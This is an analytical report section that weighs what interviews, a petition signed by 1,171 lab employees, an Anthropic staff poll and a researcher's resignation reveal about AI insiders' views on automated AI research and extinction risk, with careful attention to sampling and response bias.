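In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from laboratories and universities in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked both groups whether AI systems will take over AI research, and whether that would lead to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which each system builds a better successor faster than the last.

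Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company, which Field and colleagues define as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Four more had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and two worked for nonprofits. The last three were a startup founder and two researchers at a big technology company. Field and colleagues list these three under "industry", separately from the frontier companies, but in ESPAI's comparison they would share a category with the seven frontier company researchers.

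Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about 14 percent, agreed to talk. They found seven participants through papers on the subject and eight through conference workshops on related topics. They found the other ten through professional connections and by asking earlier participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Recruiting this way is sensible for collecting a wide range of arguments, but not for estimating how common each one is.

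Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only five did not, so at least four of the nine academics must have. The groups differed more over how AI would reach that point. Most laboratory researchers saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. The participants who were little concerned about the risks were also mostly academics.

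ESPAI respondents did not dismiss the idea either. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In the argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was an "even chance". On this subject at least, the laboratories and the wider field therefore seem to differ in degree.

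The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave. All the participants at frontier companies had been thinking about automated AI research, and they described regular discussions at work, which their leaders encouraged. A doctoral student, by contrast, doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem". This fits the ESPAI results, in which only about one respondent in ten had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

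A former laboratory researcher attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside had repeatedly heard arguments that progress would stall and then seen them fail. If that is the main cause, laboratory staff are better informed and their opinions deserve extra weight. But participants also offered less flattering explanations. Some at the laboratories said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia and join them, and skeptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. There are pressures in universities too, where another doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

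The information gap may also grow. Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve the AI systems best at coding and research for their own use. If they are right, authors outside the laboratories will know less about the most capable systems, and their answers will become a poorer guide to what insiders think.

Seven current employees are too few to estimate what percentage of a workforce of thousands holds a given view, and Field and colleagues don't claim a consensus. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into positions. A writer can cite the study for how some laboratory researchers reason and how they contrast with academics, preferably mentioning that it included only seven current laboratory employees.

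### A statement with 1,171 signatures

A far larger group, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities advancing faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

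The statement's signatories want governments and companies to have the means to slow down, but they do not call for a slowdown now. Most respondents to the November survey reported by Sandle did favor slowing or stopping, so citing the statement alongside that survey treats two different positions as one.

The statement also contains no probability. Employees who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and at 50 percent could both sign it sincerely, and so could someone who mainly fears cyberattacks. Some signatories added personal comments, and these varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge about a possible need for coordination. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, was concerned with whether the technology will serve the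 public interest.

The signatories selected themselves, and the petition records only agreement. An employee who didn't sign may have rejected the statement, never heard of it or preferred not to sign in public. Amodei's signature may also have made it easier for people at Anthropic to add theirs, and counting names can't correct for that. Calculating the share of staff who signed would also require a fixed list of companies. Commenters include the chief scientists of Thinking Machines and Inherent, neither of which is among the five companies that Field and colleagues counted as frontier.

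*Pacing the Frontier* is, however, much better evidence than ESPAI that people building frontier AI are publicly worried about losing control of it, because it lists its signatories' names and employers. They include research scientists and engineers as well as the people who direct them, such as Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist of OpenAI), Jared Kaplan (chief science officer of Anthropic) and Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist of Meta AI). The worry therefore extends well beyond junior staff and safety teams.

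AI Impacts thanked Julian Schrittwieser for taking part in its 2022 survey, and he also signed the statement as an employee of Anthropic.

### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

Anthropic has polled its employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their expectations with those of the American public. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a long summary on a Korean developer forum, describes the method. From August 9 to 12, 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Later that month, the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults from an online panel.

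| Expectation or experience | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| With AI, a work task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers |

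The Nobel question was one of eight about when AI could do a task as well as a skilled professional. The easiest task was writing everyday emails. As in ESPAI's question about HLMI, respondents had to consider what would be technically possible and ignore whether anyone would use it.

The 91 percent is not comparable with ESPAI's even chance of HLMI by 2047, so the two figures don't show that insiders expect human-level AI decades sooner than the field does. A Nobel-level discovery is a single achievement, while HLMI covers every task, and the 91 percent is a share of people, not a probability. ESPAI's respondents may also have changed their minds during the nearly three years of rapid progress between the two sets of answers. Even so, when over half of a company's responding staff expect AI to be capable of most of their own work by 2030, they would probably give earlier dates for HLMI than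 ESPAI's respondents did in 2023.

The poll covered every department, so the respondents include people who do not train models. They also all work for Anthropic, whose staff may differ from those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to PyTorchKR, Sacher and colleagues repeatedly note that the staff's answers are not Anthropic's plans or official forecasts.

How much non-response bias could distort these figures depends on how many employees were invited. If Anthropic had invited 2,000 people and everyone who didn't respond disagreed about the Nobel-level discovery, about 61 percent of those invited would still expect it. With 4,000 invitations, the figure would be about 30 percent. Both invitation numbers are invented, but the difference in results is why a reader should check the response rate before applying the 91 percent figure for responding staff to all staff.

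The two questionnaires also differed slightly, because US adults could answer "don't know", while employees had no such option but could skip a question. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these answers out of their results, so the 39 percent describes only adults who gave a definite answer.

The poll's largest gap, for this report, is that it did not cover the risk of extinction. It dealt with AI's capabilities, its adoption, how independently it will work, how much time it saves and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The staff's answers would fit an economic boom at least as well as a disaster. When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1 percent in 2030, compared with 5.4 percent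 for the median US adult.

A person who expects that boom may or may not also fear for humanity's survival. Among both laboratory staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ more in their experience of AI than in how they think the labor market works. The former laboratory researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the divide between laboratory staff and academics. Neither finding shows whether more experience of AI raises or lowers a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

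### A resignation and the replies to it

Individual employees have addressed that risk more directly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He expected the systems they were racing to build to be difficult, if not impossible, to control.

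Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger publicly supported him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. His reason was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (reliably getting an AI far more capable than people to do what its makers intend) and is not clearly on track to find one. But he did not endorse everything Coxon had said, because he believes Anthropic "is trying its best".

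In his post, Hubinger writes that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, which is a claim about possibility, and he does not define "we". He gives the figure of more than 10 percent as what he "personally" thinks, so a headline saying that Anthropic's researchers put the odds above 10 percent would attribute his estimate to all his colleagues.

Two days before Coxon's announcement, Pachocki published a warning that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in a personal essay that a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". Neither man gave a probability of extinction in the passages Axios quoted. Hubinger was the only laboratory employee in the article who gave a number.

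The warning also drew support from people described as "AI pioneers". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His opinion carries weight, but "pioneer" describes a person's reputation, not their employer, so a reader cannot count everyone given that label as laboratory staff. "Meaningful risk" is also imprecise, since it could stand for 2 percent or 40 percent.

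Hubinger's estimate can be compared with ESPAI's, with some care. He was writing about the death of all humans within ten years, a narrower event than the one in ESPAI's broadest question. Since he put the narrower event above 10 percent, he would have to put the broader one above 10 percent too, to be consistent. He would therefore have been among the 47 percent of published researchers who answered 10 percent or more in the 2023 survey, though many of them may have been thinking of later or less deadly outcomes than he was.

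How much to trust such statements depends partly on what the speaker gives up by making them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told Axios that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. His complaint is a good reason to compare executives' warnings with their companies' conduct, but it applies less to Coxon, who gave up his job.

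But a resignation and a few posts cannot show how common a view is. Employees who think the danger is negligible have less reason to say so publicly, and worried employees may keep quiet to protect their careers. A poll of Anthropic's staff taken after Coxon left would also not include him. If the most worried people tend to resign, the remaining staff will appear less worried even though nobody has changed their mind. Recruitment could have the opposite effect, since some people join laboratories to work on safety.

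If Anthropic included ESPAI's extinction question, word for word, in its next staff poll and published the results and response rate, readers could see how many of Hubinger's colleagues agree with him and whether they are more worried than the published researchers ESPAI surveyed.
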